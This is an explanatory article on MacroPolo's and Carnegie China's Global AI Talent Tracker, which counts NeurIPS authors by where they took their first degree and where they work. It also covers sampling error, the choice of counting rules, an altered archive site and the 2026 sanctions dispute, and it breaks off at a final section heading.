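# MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker and the debate over where AI researchers train and work

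## What the Global AI Talent Tracker is and who made it

The Global AI Talent Tracker is a series of counts that estimate where the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers come from, where they trained and where they work. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, published the first count in June 2020 and a second in 2023. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and its former head published a third count in September 2026 at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The best-known finding is from the second count, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which put the share of top researchers with an undergraduate degree from a university in China at 47% in 2022, up from 29% in 2019. This figure is based on where researchers took their first degree, not on their citizenship, so it does not show that half of the world's top AI researchers are Chinese. Many of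 the researchers it counts no longer live in China.

All three counts define "top" researchers as people with a paper accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018). Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, and UC San Diego (2017) described this one as the largest of the yearly machine-learning conferences, with nearly 8,000 people attending that December. Reviewers accepted 21.6% of submissions for 2019 and 25.6% for 2022. MacroPolo called researchers with accepted papers "top-tier" and equated them with roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, which is loose because an acceptance rate is a share of papers, not people. A small number of accepted papers are also chosen for a talk at the conference, called an oral presentation. In 2017 there were forty of these from more than 3,000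 submissions, according to Duke University's *Congratulations to Wei Wen for his oral presentation in NIPS 2017* (2017).

MacroPolo was the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute, which former US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson founded in 2011 to work on relations between the United States and China. The institute is non-partisan and privately funded, and it is based in Chicago with offices in Washington and Beijing. MacroPolo covered China's economy, technology and politics, and preferred interactive charts and databases to long papers.

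### From forty talks to ten thousand authors

The idea of using NeurIPS to measure AI talent predates the tracker. An earlier MacroPolo project page, *The Talent*, criticised existing maps of AI talent for showing only a single moment and for counting people without regard to skill. Counting oral presentations could address the second problem, and Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, had already gone through those from 2017. MacroPolo fellow Matt Sheehan summarised the result in MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which reported that 14% of authors were of Chinese origin and 1% worked at Chinese institutions, a gap that later counts have tried to measure properly.

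Joy Dantong Ma, MacroPolo's associate director, did the same for the next year's conference in *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019). The 30 oral papers of 2018 had 113 authors. Sixty per cent worked at American institutions, but only 29% had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States. Ten of the authors were Chinese. Nine were already in the United States, and the tenth was due to arrive within months for graduate school. The five who had finished their graduate degrees had all stayed.

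Ten people is a thin base for a claim about a country's talent. Sheehan's study, which followed in May 2019, widened the view to the 3,824 authors of the other accepted papers, and the picture changed. About a quarter of these authors were Chinese-born by Sheehan's estimate, against 9% of the oral authors. A third of that group worked at Chinese institutions and 59% at American ones. So the striking result that China had kept none of its best people held only at the very peak. (Sheehan's own estimate came from looking up 69 authors, and Sheehan warned that any one conference gives a "necessarily incomplete" measure.)

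In July, Ma looked back over a decade in MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, which estimated that the number of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese undergraduate education grew from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. Of some 2,800 such authors over the ten years, about three-quarters were working outside China, most of them in the United States. This was the first of the counts to show growth as well as departure, though MIT Technology Review's headline, *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, referred to the brain drain.

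The tracker appeared on 9 June 2020, and the Paulson Institute (2020) named Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee as its authors. They sampled authors from any country at the 2019 conference and traced each person from undergraduate degree through graduate school to current employer. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) gave the 2020 edition's main finding, that American institutions employed nearly 60% of top-tier researchers.

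The tracker's creators published their views on immigration alongside the counts. Ma had written in April 2019 that America should "double down" on importing foreign talent, and Sheehan said at the 2020 launch that the American advantage would disappear if the country began closing its doors. These recommendations are separate from the counts, and I don't think they are a reason to discount the data. The creators explained their methods, and the later editions reported a trend that fits the original story of American strength less well.

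The second count, the 2023 edition, used the December 2022 conference, and the institute didn't announce it until 6 March 2024, so the same figures circulate under three different years. The press covered it widely. Yang (2024), in MIT Technology Review, interviewed the authors and directed readers to the interactive chart of researchers moving between countries. In Seoul, The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* said China's share had nearly doubled in three years, which overstates a rise from 29% to 47%.

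The institute titled its own 2024 release *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest*. The same month, The New York Times published *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* Both headlines were fair to the data, since the institute's was about where researchers work and the newspaper's was about where they earned their first degrees.

MacroPolo shut down the following year. According to its closing notice, which was online by April 2025, the Paulson Institute would, after eight years, direct its independent research towards supporting its own programmes. In December 2025 Sheehan, by then publishing with the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and a co-author revisited the 2020 edition's sample of 675 researchers to find out whether the Chinese researchers in the United States had since returned to China.

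Damien Ma, who had led MacroPolo and is now director of Carnegie China (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026), revived the full count. He wrote the new edition with Binyi Yang. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* came out on 23 September 2026 and covers the 2025 conference, which had grown to 5,823 papers and 25,677 authors. Using AI tools, Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors, a far larger sample than before, and found 41% of them working in China and 34% in the United States. Stan (2026) reported the reversal for the technology site The Next Web in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

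### Four measures that sound alike

A reader who saw the headlines of 2024 and 2026 could be forgiven for thinking that China had overtaken the United States twice. The earlier headline was about degrees and the later one about jobs. An invented group of 100 researchers makes the difference plain. Fifty of them took their undergraduate degree in China, twenty in the United States and thirty in other countries, and they have since moved about:

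| Undergraduate degree | Now in China | Now in the US | Now elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 28 | 18 | 4 | 50 |
| United States | 1 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 12 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 48 | 22 | 100 |

The *origin share* is the percentage of all counted researchers who took their undergraduate degree in a given country. The right-hand column shows it as 50% for China and 20% for the United States. In these studies, a "Chinese-origin researcher" is anyone with an undergraduate degree from a university in China, whatever their nationality or birthplace, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California counts as American.

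The *work share* is the percentage of all counted researchers who now study or work in a given country, or at institutions based there. The bottom row shows a work share of 30% for China and 48% for the United States. China leads this invented group on one measure and trails on the other, and the two results are consistent.

A country's *retention rate* is the percentage of its own graduates who now work there. In this group, 28 of China's 50 graduates work in China, or 56%, and 18 of the United States' 20 work in the United States, or 90%. The 28 may include people who went abroad for a doctorate and came back, because the measure compares only where people earned their undergraduate degrees and where they work now. A country can also have a higher retention rate but fewer retained graduates, as the United States does here compared with China (18 against 28).

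A host country's *stay rate* is the percentage of foreigners who trained or worked there and are still there after a stated time. Calculating it requires a starting group and a date, and the table gives neither. Suppose that 20 of the 50 Chinese-origin researchers finished a doctorate in the United States five years ago, and that 16 of them are still in the country. The five-year stay rate is 80%. This rate covers only those 20 and leaves out the 30 who did not take an American doctorate, so it doesn't show what percentage of its researchers China loses. Sheehan's follow-up of December 2025 is about the stay rate, whereas the number of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China is a matter of retention.

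### Which pages to trust

People who look up the tracker online can find figures that neither MacroPolo nor Carnegie published, because of an archive site under the domain name "archivemacropolo". In December 2025 the site still held MacroPolo's own pages, including Ma's July 2019 study and the regional breakdowns in *Regional Dives*, along with a closing notice that nothing new would be added.

By spring 2026 the site had new material. One page has the old title, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, with the label "Version 3.0" and no named author. An essay, *The US-China AI Race Is a Talent Race* (2025), refers to "our" tracker. The home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, uses the name MacroPolo Archive and does not identify an operator. The version number doesn't distinguish the site's tracker from the Carnegie edition, which Ma and Yang also call "v3.0".

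The altered tracker page can be distinguished from the MacroPolo and Carnegie Endowment editions by its figures. It lists 72% of China-educated researchers as working at institutions in the United States and 11% in China, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's published figures for 2019 were about 56% in the United States and 34% in China, so the two differ even for the base year. The altered page also shows China's share falling after 2019, while the Carnegie Endowment edition shows China's retention rate rising from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. If 69% of Chinese-origin researchers work in China, at most 31% can work in the United States, less than half of the altered page's 72%.

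It is hard to see how a different sample could turn 69% into 11%. The altered page lists two other conferences besides NeurIPS, and a change of conference might well move a percentage, but only by some points. The site also gives two different figures for the share of top researchers educated in China, 38% on the tracker page and 47% on the home page.

The safe sources for the 2020 and 2023 editions are the pages on MacroPolo's original domain, the Paulson Institute's two press releases, and archived copies from before 2026 that carry the closing notice. The safe source for the 2025 data is Carnegie's own page. An article that puts 72% of China-educated researchers in the United States, or 11% in China, may well contain numbers from the altered site.

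## How to count top AI researchers by country, and where the count can go wrong

Even the genuine editions depend on choices that can move a country's share by several points. Anyone who counts researchers by country has to decide whom to count, how to sample them, what makes a person's origin Chinese or American, where that person works, and how much weight each person gets. MacroPolo and its successors kept most of these choices fixed from one count to the next, which makes the counts easier to compare over time but doesn't correct any errors in the choices themselves.

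### Whom to count

MacroPolo chose NeurIPS authors because it expected them to lead research breakthroughs. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* bases its "top 20%" label on the paper acceptance rate and reports that 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers to the 2019 conference.

However, people who submit more papers are more likely to be counted. If every paper had the same 21.6% chance of acceptance and the outcomes were independent, someone with one submission would have a 21.6% chance of being counted, someone with five would have a 70% chance, and a professor who had co-authored a dozen student papers would have a 95% chance. A student who ran one experiment for an accepted paper is also counted, with the same weight as the professor.

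"Author of a paper at a selective conference" is a safer description than "top 20%". Many people who do AI research never submit to NeurIPS, so its authors could be much less than a fifth of the field. Submissions to the conference also rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, and the number of accepted papers roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. The Carnegie edition still describes the authors as the "Navy Seals" of the field, which is too flattering for a group of 25,677 people.

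A second worry is that researchers in the two countries have different reasons to publish. The Economist, which redid MacroPolo's count for the 2025 conference, pointed out that scientists at Chinese institutions often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Many of America's best researchers work in secretive company labs that publish little. Both effects would raise China's share of researchers by place of work, relative to America's, but The Economist did not estimate how large either effect is.

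The effect on origin shares is harder to guess, because many of the researchers at American labs who are missing from the conference count may have studied in China. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% had a Chinese undergraduate degree. But the 483 included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the gap may not mean that the conference overstates the Chinese-origin share of American AI talent. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China. The figures for the two companies differ too much to show whether the conference overstates or understates that share.

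Another method is to count everyone active in AI research. Digital Science, a company that sells data on scientific publishing, does this, and its figures put China much further ahead. It counts 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026). That is a ratio of about 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 from the Carnegie edition's shares by country of work (41% and 34%). The wider population includes more beginners, and Digital Science counts 47% of China's researchers as students, compared with about 30% in the West.

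The Berlin think tank interface covers a still broader group by studying the AI workforce through people's online career profiles. This includes engineers who build systems but never write papers. The count also depends on who keeps a profile online and what job title they give themselves. This kind of data is more useful than a list of conference authors to a government that wants to know whether its companies can hire enough engineers, but it isn't much use for finding the people behind new methods.

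### How to draw the sample

Tracing a career by hand takes time, so the early counts used samples. The four designs differ more than the shared MacroPolo name suggests:

| Count | Conference | Accepted papers | Researchers counted | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 edition | NeurIPS 2019 | 1,428 | 675 | Random sample |
| 2023 edition | NeurIPS 2022 | 2,671 | No figure on the results page | Random sample |
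| The Economist | NeurIPS 2025 | 5,823 | Almost 4,000 | Authors of 600 random papers |
| Carnegie edition | NeurIPS 2025 | 5,823 | 10,280 | Authors with full career histories |

It matters whether MacroPolo sampled people or papers for its 2020 edition, and accounts differ. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, described a random selection of authors. The Economist sampled whole papers and counted the people who wrote them, and said it was applying MacroPolo's method. If MacroPolo did the same, its 675 authors would have come from about 175 papers, with an average of 3.9 authors each.

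MacroPolo found that 29% of the 675 authors had a Chinese undergraduate degree. If it drew the authors independently, the standard error is the square root of 0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 675, or about 1.75 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, 3.4 points either way.

Co-authors tend to resemble each other, though. A paper from a laboratory in Beijing may have five authors who all studied in China, and the fifth adds little information once the first four are known. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of authors per paper and r is the correlation between authors of the same paper. MacroPolo's value of r is unknown, so assume 0.3. With 3.9 authors per paper, the variance grows by a factor of 1.87 and the margin by the square root of that, to about 4.7 points. The 675 people are then worth about 360 independent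 ones, and the 29% could plausibly be anything from 24% to 34%. (Sampling an eighth of all the papers narrows both margins slightly, which these sums ignore.)

A margin of error of five points is too small to account for the rise to 47% three years later, but subgroups have larger margins. The 2020 edition's retention rate for China came from only about 196 people, 29% of the sample, so its margin was more than six points before any allowance for co-authors. MacroPolo warned about this problem on the regional page of the 2023 edition, which counted fewer than 35 researchers for the whole Middle East. With 35 people, a share of 50% has a margin of about 17 points. MacroPolo's forerunner study of May 2019 used an even smaller group. It reported that 78% of Chinese-born researchers with American graduate degrees had stayed at American institutions, based on 11 people out of 14, and gave a margin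 of 22 points either way.

Larger samples reduce this kind of error. The Economist's 600 papers had about 6.6 authors each, and assuming the same correlation, its figure of 51% for China's origin share has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) uses the institutions listed on every accepted paper of 2025 instead of a sample. Those institutions show where authors are now, but not where they went to college.

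The Carnegie edition covers the most researchers but has a different weakness, which is that they aren't a random sample. Its 10,280 researchers are the 40% of the year's authors whose full career histories were available on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. Researchers enter these histories themselves, and Stan reported that Ma and Yang had people check the results the AI tools produced from them. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but no margin-of-error formula accounts for differences between people who fill in a form completely and people who don't.

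Students may be more likely than senior researchers to list their first degrees on OpenReview, because they have little else to list. In its handbook for the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) told authors to keep their publications and current affiliations up to date there, because organisers use the profiles to spot conflicts of interest. A first degree from twenty years ago has little bearing on such conflicts, so a senior researcher has little reason to add it. If so, the Carnegie edition over-represents younger researchers. Digital Science's figures suggest that China's researchers are younger, so this would raise China's share.

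The Economist's random papers offer a rough check because they come from the same conference. China's origin share was 51% in that sample and 57% in the Carnegie edition. For both figures to be right, the 60% of authors whom Carnegie left out would need a Chinese-origin share of about 47%, ten points lower than among those it included. That is quite possible, though the two counts differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap.

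### How to assign an origin

The undergraduate-degree rule is practical because researchers list their degrees on their websites but rarely their citizenship. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) treat the degree as a rough proxy for citizenship.

Under this rule, a Chinese citizen who earns a first degree in the United States and stays to work counts as an American-origin researcher whom the United States has retained. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and went to college at Princeton, would count this way. Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University and now has tenure at MIT, would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States. They would appear in different rows of the table, although both spent their childhoods in China and made their careers in the United States.

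In the Carnegie edition, only 13% of researchers have an American first degree. Even if one in five of those were Chinese citizens (a hypothetical figure), counting them under China would add less than three points to its share. Other corrections would lower China's share, because some foreigners take first degrees in China and some Chinese graduates have since become American citizens. Classifying researchers by first degree is therefore tolerable for statements about where they trained, but it is a poor basis for statements about nationality and no basis for statements about loyalty.

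MacroPolo's forerunner study looked up 69 of the 1,087 authors who had Chinese surnames and, where it could find the location of their high school, used that instead. This method would reclassify someone who left China at eighteen for an American college, but not Li, who finished high school in New Jersey. Few researchers mention their high schools. The study had to look people up because a surname can't show whether someone is from Shanghai or from a family that has lived in Singapore or California for generations.

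### How to assign a workplace

A researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing, works in China if the count goes by location, but in the United States if it goes by the employer's headquarters. The forerunner study used headquarters and gave this laboratory as its example. Kaiming He worked there when he and his colleagues wrote their paper on residual networks, a way of training very deep neural networks. A count by headquarters would have credited the paper, which 凤凰网 (Phoenix New Media's news site) described as this century's most cited research, to the United States.

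Moving one researcher from China's count to the United States' changes the gap between the two countries by two people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 authors work at American companies' laboratories in China. Counting them by company headquarters instead of where they work would lower China's share by two percentage points and raise the United States' share by two, so a Chinese lead of seven points would fall to three.

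The 2020 edition used both rules, according to the notes under its charts. It used headquarters to identify researchers at American institutions, and physical location to show how many Chinese-origin researchers were in China and how many in the United States, so combining the two sets of figures mixes definitions. Outside universities, most top-tier researchers in Europe work for American companies, according to the 2023 edition's regional page, which mentions Google's DeepMind in London and its laboratory in Zurich. A count by headquarters places these researchers in the United States.

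Counting researchers by where they work is better for questions about visas and about which country's universities and start-ups have those researchers nearby. Counting them by where their employer is headquartered is better for questions about who directs the research and owns the results. Journalists rarely say which rule a number is based on, and they use phrases such as "in China" and "at Chinese institutions" interchangeably.

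A smaller complication is how to count Hong Kong. The forerunner study counted institutions based there as Chinese, while other counts list the city separately. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, another large machine-learning meeting, Hong Kong accounted for 7.7% of papers. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported that social media users noticed that adding Hong Kong's share to mainland China's would take the total past half.

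### Heads, fractions and missing degrees

If eight people in China write one paper and two people in the United States write another, a head count gives China 80% of the authors. A fractional count gives each paper one point and splits it among the authors, so each country gets 50%. Head counts therefore favour countries with larger teams. They suit questions about the number of trained people, while fractional counts suit questions about research output.

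MacroPolo counted people for its country shares but used fractional counts to rank institutions, so the two sets of results can diverge. Rankings can also change from one analysis to another. The Carnegie edition ranked Peking University first and Tsinghua second for 2025, while Praas and colleagues' analysis of all the year's papers ranked Tsinghua first, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

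A head count based on randomly drawn papers gives more weight to prolific authors. The Economist's random papers had about 6.6 authors each, but Carnegie's 25,677 authors across 5,823 papers average only 4.4 per paper. This is probably because Carnegie listed each person once and the average author was on about one and a half papers. Someone with three papers was roughly three times as likely to appear in The Economist's sample as someone with one. If prolific authors are more common in one country, this raises that country's share.

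Writers also make mistakes when they report a share of authors as a share of papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, a blog analysis from March 2026, reported that The Economist had found about half of papers involved researchers with a Chinese academic background, but The Economist had counted authors. If half of all authors studied in China and a paper has six or seven authors, the share of papers with at least one such author should be well above half.

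Finally, a counter who can't find someone's first degree can drop that person or keep them in the total as "unknown". Suppose that out of 100 authors, 51 earned their first degree in China, 39 earned it elsewhere and 10 have no degree on record. China's share is 51% with the unknowns in the total and 57% without them. Two counts of the same people could therefore differ by six points, which is also the gap between The Economist's figure and the Carnegie edition's.

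Dropping people from the sample skews the count unless they resemble those who remain. In the forerunner study, MacroPolo dropped some authors with Chinese surnames who worked at Chinese institutions because it could not find their undergraduate degrees. Those authors were very probably Chinese-born, so leaving them out lowers the Chinese share and makes China look worse at keeping its researchers. MacroPolo thought the omission might partly offset its undercount of Chinese-born people with American degrees, but both errors should lower the Chinese share.

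### A dispute that could distort the next count

The next count could miss researchers whose papers are barred from NeurIPS or who boycott it, and no sampling method can fix that. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook for its December conference that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool covering many Chinese companies, including Huawei. Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and to withdraw their services, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

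Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS apologised on 27 March and limited the ban to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, a much narrower group. NeurIPS blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential scientific body, had by then stopped funding trips to NeurIPS. In April, according to The Wire China, it was still refusing to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assessed scientists' work. For those scientists, this weakens the promotion incentive that may have inflated China's numbers before. One Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing at NeurIPS said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would harm their careers.

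An anonymous account can't show how many papers went elsewhere, and the quick reversal came well before the May deadline. But if China's share of authors at the 2026 conference falls, anyone counting should first check how many Chinese researchers submitted. A conference from the same year that wasn't boycotted would better indicate whether China's pool of researchers had shrunk.

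## How to read and compare the results for 2019, 2022 and 2025

Between 2019 and 2025, China's share of NeurIPS authors rose sharply, both by first degree and by workplace, while the United States' share fell on both measures. Comparing the years takes some care because there are two slightly different sets of figures for 2022. MacroPolo published one in its 2023 edition, and Ma and Yang published the other in the Carnegie edition, as the baseline for their own results.

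MacroPolo presented most of its 2022 results as charts, so several figures below come from press accounts, including MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024). Others come from The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* and a Korean newspaper report on the Carnegie edition, 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

| Measure | 2019 | 2022, first published | 2022, restated | 2025 |
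|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's origin share | 29%, MacroPolo | 47%, MacroPolo | 46%, Carnegie Endowment | 57%, Carnegie Endowment |
| US origin share | 20%, The Economist | about 18%, The New York Times | 20%, 헤럴드경제 | 13%, Carnegie Endowment |
| China's work share | 11%, MacroPolo | 28%, MIT Technology Review | 27%, Carnegie Endowment | 41%, Carnegie Endowment |
| US work share | 59%, The Economist | about two-fifths, MIT Technology Review | 46%, Carnegie Endowment | 34%, Carnegie Endowment |
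| China's retention rate | 34%, MacroPolo | 58%, The Economist | 57%, Carnegie Endowment | 69%, Carnegie Endowment |
| US retention rate | about 90%, MacroPolo | about 85%, estimate | – | 89%, Carnegie Endowment |

The 85% is a rough calculation. American-origin researchers made up 37% of those at US institutions in 2022, according to the commentary *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*. That is 15% to 17% of all the researchers counted. Dividing it by the share who are of American origin, 18% to 20%, gives roughly 85%.

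The changes in China's figures since 2019 are much too large to be due to chance. The United States keeps nearly all of its own graduates, about the same share as in 2019, but they are a shrinking part of the total.

### Two baselines for 2022

For most measures, it makes little difference which set of 2022 figures a reader uses, because the two are within two points of each other. The exception is the American work share, which rose from about 40% to 46%. Neither the Carnegie edition's key takeaways nor the press coverage explains the increase.

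Two changes could explain this, though both are guesses. The tracker may have switched to counting people by their employer's headquarters, which would add American companies' European staff to the US share while barely lowering China's. The sample may also have changed. 헤럴드경제 reports 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers in the restated data, or 46.3% of the total, which implies a sample of about 3,150.

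The US work share has fallen by 12 points since 2022 with the restated figures as the baseline, but by well under 10 points with the original ones.

Whether one of Carnegie's takeaways is true also depends on the starting figure. Ma and Yang reported that the share of researchers working in the United States who have a Chinese first degree rose by four points, which their data imply was from about 32% to 36%. But *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* gives the 2023 edition's figure as 38%. This fits MacroPolo's own statement that Chinese-origin and American-origin researchers together made up 75% of the group (38% plus 37%). Measured from 38%, the share fell slightly. A safer claim is that researchers with Chinese first degrees have made up a third or a little more of those working in the United States since 2022.

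Readers should take both figures from Carnegie when comparing 2022 with 2025, and both from MacroPolo when comparing 2019 with 2022. Comparing 2019 with 2025 requires figures from both publishers, so round numbers are best.

### How well The Economist's count agrees

The table sets The Economist's results for the 2025 conference beside Carnegie's.

| Measure, 2025 | The Economist | Carnegie edition | Carnegie ÷ Economist |
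|---|---|---|---|
| China's origin share | 51% | 57.4% | 1.13 |
| US origin share | 12% | 13.3% | 1.11 |
| China's work share | 37% | 40.6% | 1.10 |
| US work share | 32% | 34.2% | 1.07 |
| China's retention rate | 68% | 68.7% | 1.01 |

Sampling error can explain the gaps in both American shares and in the retention rate. With the same allowance for co-authors as before, chance should rarely make the two counts of China's origin share differ by more than about 2.7 points, so the gap of more than six points needs another explanation. The 3.6-point gap in China's work share is borderline. Co-authors probably share a workplace more often than a country of first degree, which would widen the margin of error, perhaps enough to cover the gap.

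The right-hand column shows that all four of Carnegie's shares are higher than The Economist's, by 7% to 13%, but the retention rates are almost the same. This may also be because The Economist kept people with missing information in its total and Carnegie left them out. That difference would not affect retention, because the retention calculation excludes anyone with no known first degree. Carnegie's sample may also over-represent young researchers in China, but that alone would not raise the American shares.

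The ratio of China to the United States is nearly the same in both counts, at about 4.3 to 1 for first degrees and 1.2 to 1 for workplaces, so China's lead among NeurIPS authors holds up well. Its origin share is less certain and could be anywhere from a bare majority to close to 60%.

### Where China's gain came from

A country's work share can rise because it educates more of the world's researchers or because it keeps more of those it educates. Multiplying the origin share by the retention rate gives the percentage of all counted researchers who studied in China and work there now:

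- 2022: 46% × 57% = 26%
- 2025: 57% × 69% = 39%

China's gain since 2022 is 13 points. If only the origin share had risen, the 2025 result would have been 57% × 57%, or about 32%, a gain of six points. If only the retention rate had risen, it would have been 46% × 69%, also about 32%. The remaining point comes from the two rising together, since China now keeps a larger fraction of a larger group. About half of the gain therefore comes from China producing more of the authors and half from keeping more of them. Researchers with foreign first degrees add only about one point, which brings China's total work share to 41%.

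The same calculation for 2019 is 29% × 34%, or about 10%. Production and retention contributed about equally to the rise between 2019 and 2022 as well.

Most of the Chinese-origin researchers China has retained never left. By 2025 about three-fifths of Chinese-origin authors had gone on to postgraduate study in China, and 28% of those with graduate degrees from abroad had returned, according to The Economist. Out of 100 Chinese-origin researchers, 60 stayed for graduate school, 40 left and about 11 of those 40 came back. To reach the overall retention rate of 68%, about 57 of the 60 who stayed must still be in China. Returnees are about one in six of those retained, even though the return rate has more than doubled from 12% in 2019.

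Some of this retention is provisional. A doctoral student in Beijing who plans to move to California next year counts as retained today.

### A smaller share of a larger conference

NeurIPS more than doubled in size, so the United States almost certainly has more authors there than before, even though the American work share fell from 46% to 34%.

Multiplying each country's work share by the number of accepted papers gives a rough index of its total. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares to one decimal place:

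- United States: 46.4% × 2,671 = 1,239 in 2022, and 34.2% × 5,823 = 1,991 in 2025
- China: 27.1% × 2,671 = 724 in 2022, and 40.6% × 5,823 = 2,364 in 2025

The American index rose by about 60% and China's more than tripled. These indexes don't count people, but if the authors whom Carnegie traced resemble the rest, about 8,800 of the conference's 25,677 authors worked in the United States in 2025 and about 10,400 in China.

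The growth rates are reliable only if the number of different authors per paper stayed about the same and the two totals cover the same kinds of paper. If a tenth of the 2025 papers were of a kind that the 2022 total left out, the American rise would be about 45% rather than 60%. Only a much bigger discrepancy would turn the rise into a fall.

A conference that doubles in size in three years has probably also become less exclusive, at least relative to the number of people doing AI research when the tracker began. Some of the new authors in both countries would not have had a paper at the conference in 2019, so the results don't show that China has three times as many researchers of the same calibre.

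The Economist projected that researchers based in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. The arithmetic is reasonable. The ratio rose from about 0.7 in 2022 to nearly 1.2 in 2025, and another increase by the same factor would bring it to about 1.9. However, half of China's recent gain came from retention, which is already near 70% and can't exceed 100%, so I would treat two to one as only an extrapolation.

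### Why China leads and the US is still the magnet

Ma and Yang reported both that more top researchers work in China and that the United States remains a magnet for talent. The counts behind the percentages, which 헤럴드경제 published, show how both can be true:

| Researchers in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Of these, now work elsewhere | 1,847 | 155 |
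| Came from elsewhere to work there | 118 | 2,300 |
| Total working there | 4,174 | 3,514 |

The American figure in the top row follows from the other three. In China, 4,056 researchers educated there stayed to work, more than the total number working in the United States. Only 3% of the researchers working in China took their first degree in another country, compared with 65% in the United States. The United States attracted 2,300 researchers, more than half of them from China.

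The Carnegie Endowment presents the difference between arrivals and departures as a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the number of people in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so it includes moves made in earlier years. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in 2005, for example, is part of China's net loss.

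Carnegie's ratio of 30 to 1 compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States (about 1,250) with American-origin researchers in China (about 42). The ratio is this high partly because the sample has more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers as American-origin ones. About 21% of Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and about 3% of American-origin researchers work in China, so a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to have moved to the other country.

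The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and Ma and Yang said the imbalance had shrunk. But the restated 2022 data imply only about ten American-origin researchers in China. With so few people, chance could put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 1 to nearly 100 to 1. The evidence that the imbalance shrank is therefore weak, although the imbalance itself is real in both years.

### The top 2% and other countries

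MacroPolo also reported on a smaller group, roughly the top 2%, that it called the most elite. According to MIT Technology Review, 26% of this group in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, up from about a tenth in 2019, and 28% had earned theirs in the United States. The two countries were almost level by origin in this group, while China led by 47% to 18% in the wider one. The United States was still by far the most common workplace for the most elite researchers. Carnegie's key takeaways for 2025 include no equivalent figures, and China's lead in the wider group does not necessarily extend to this one.

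India's origin share fell from 6.2% in 2022 to 4.0% in 2025, but its total, scaled by accepted papers, grew by about 40%. India kept almost none of its researchers in 2019 and about a fifth in 2022, according to MacroPolo, which saw this as part of a wider decline in mobility. The share of all top-tier researchers working outside the country of their first degree fell by 13 points between 2019 and 2022, to 42%.

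Europe's share of researchers by origin fell from 7.2% to 6.4%, and Europe keeps only 60% of its graduates. Carnegie found it slightly more attractive as a workplace than in 2022, though ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking of top institutions.

South Korea did better. Its origin share rose from 4.8% to 5.7%, and its retention rate of 77% is second only to that of the United States. KAIST, its leading science and technology university, climbed from 15th to third among institutions. In Singapore, where 2.6% of the researchers work, both main universities entered the top 20. Google had ranked first in 2022, when eight of the top ten institutions were based in the United States. By 2025, the top ten included four institutions based in the United States, five Chinese universities and KAIST.

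### How the figures go wrong in public

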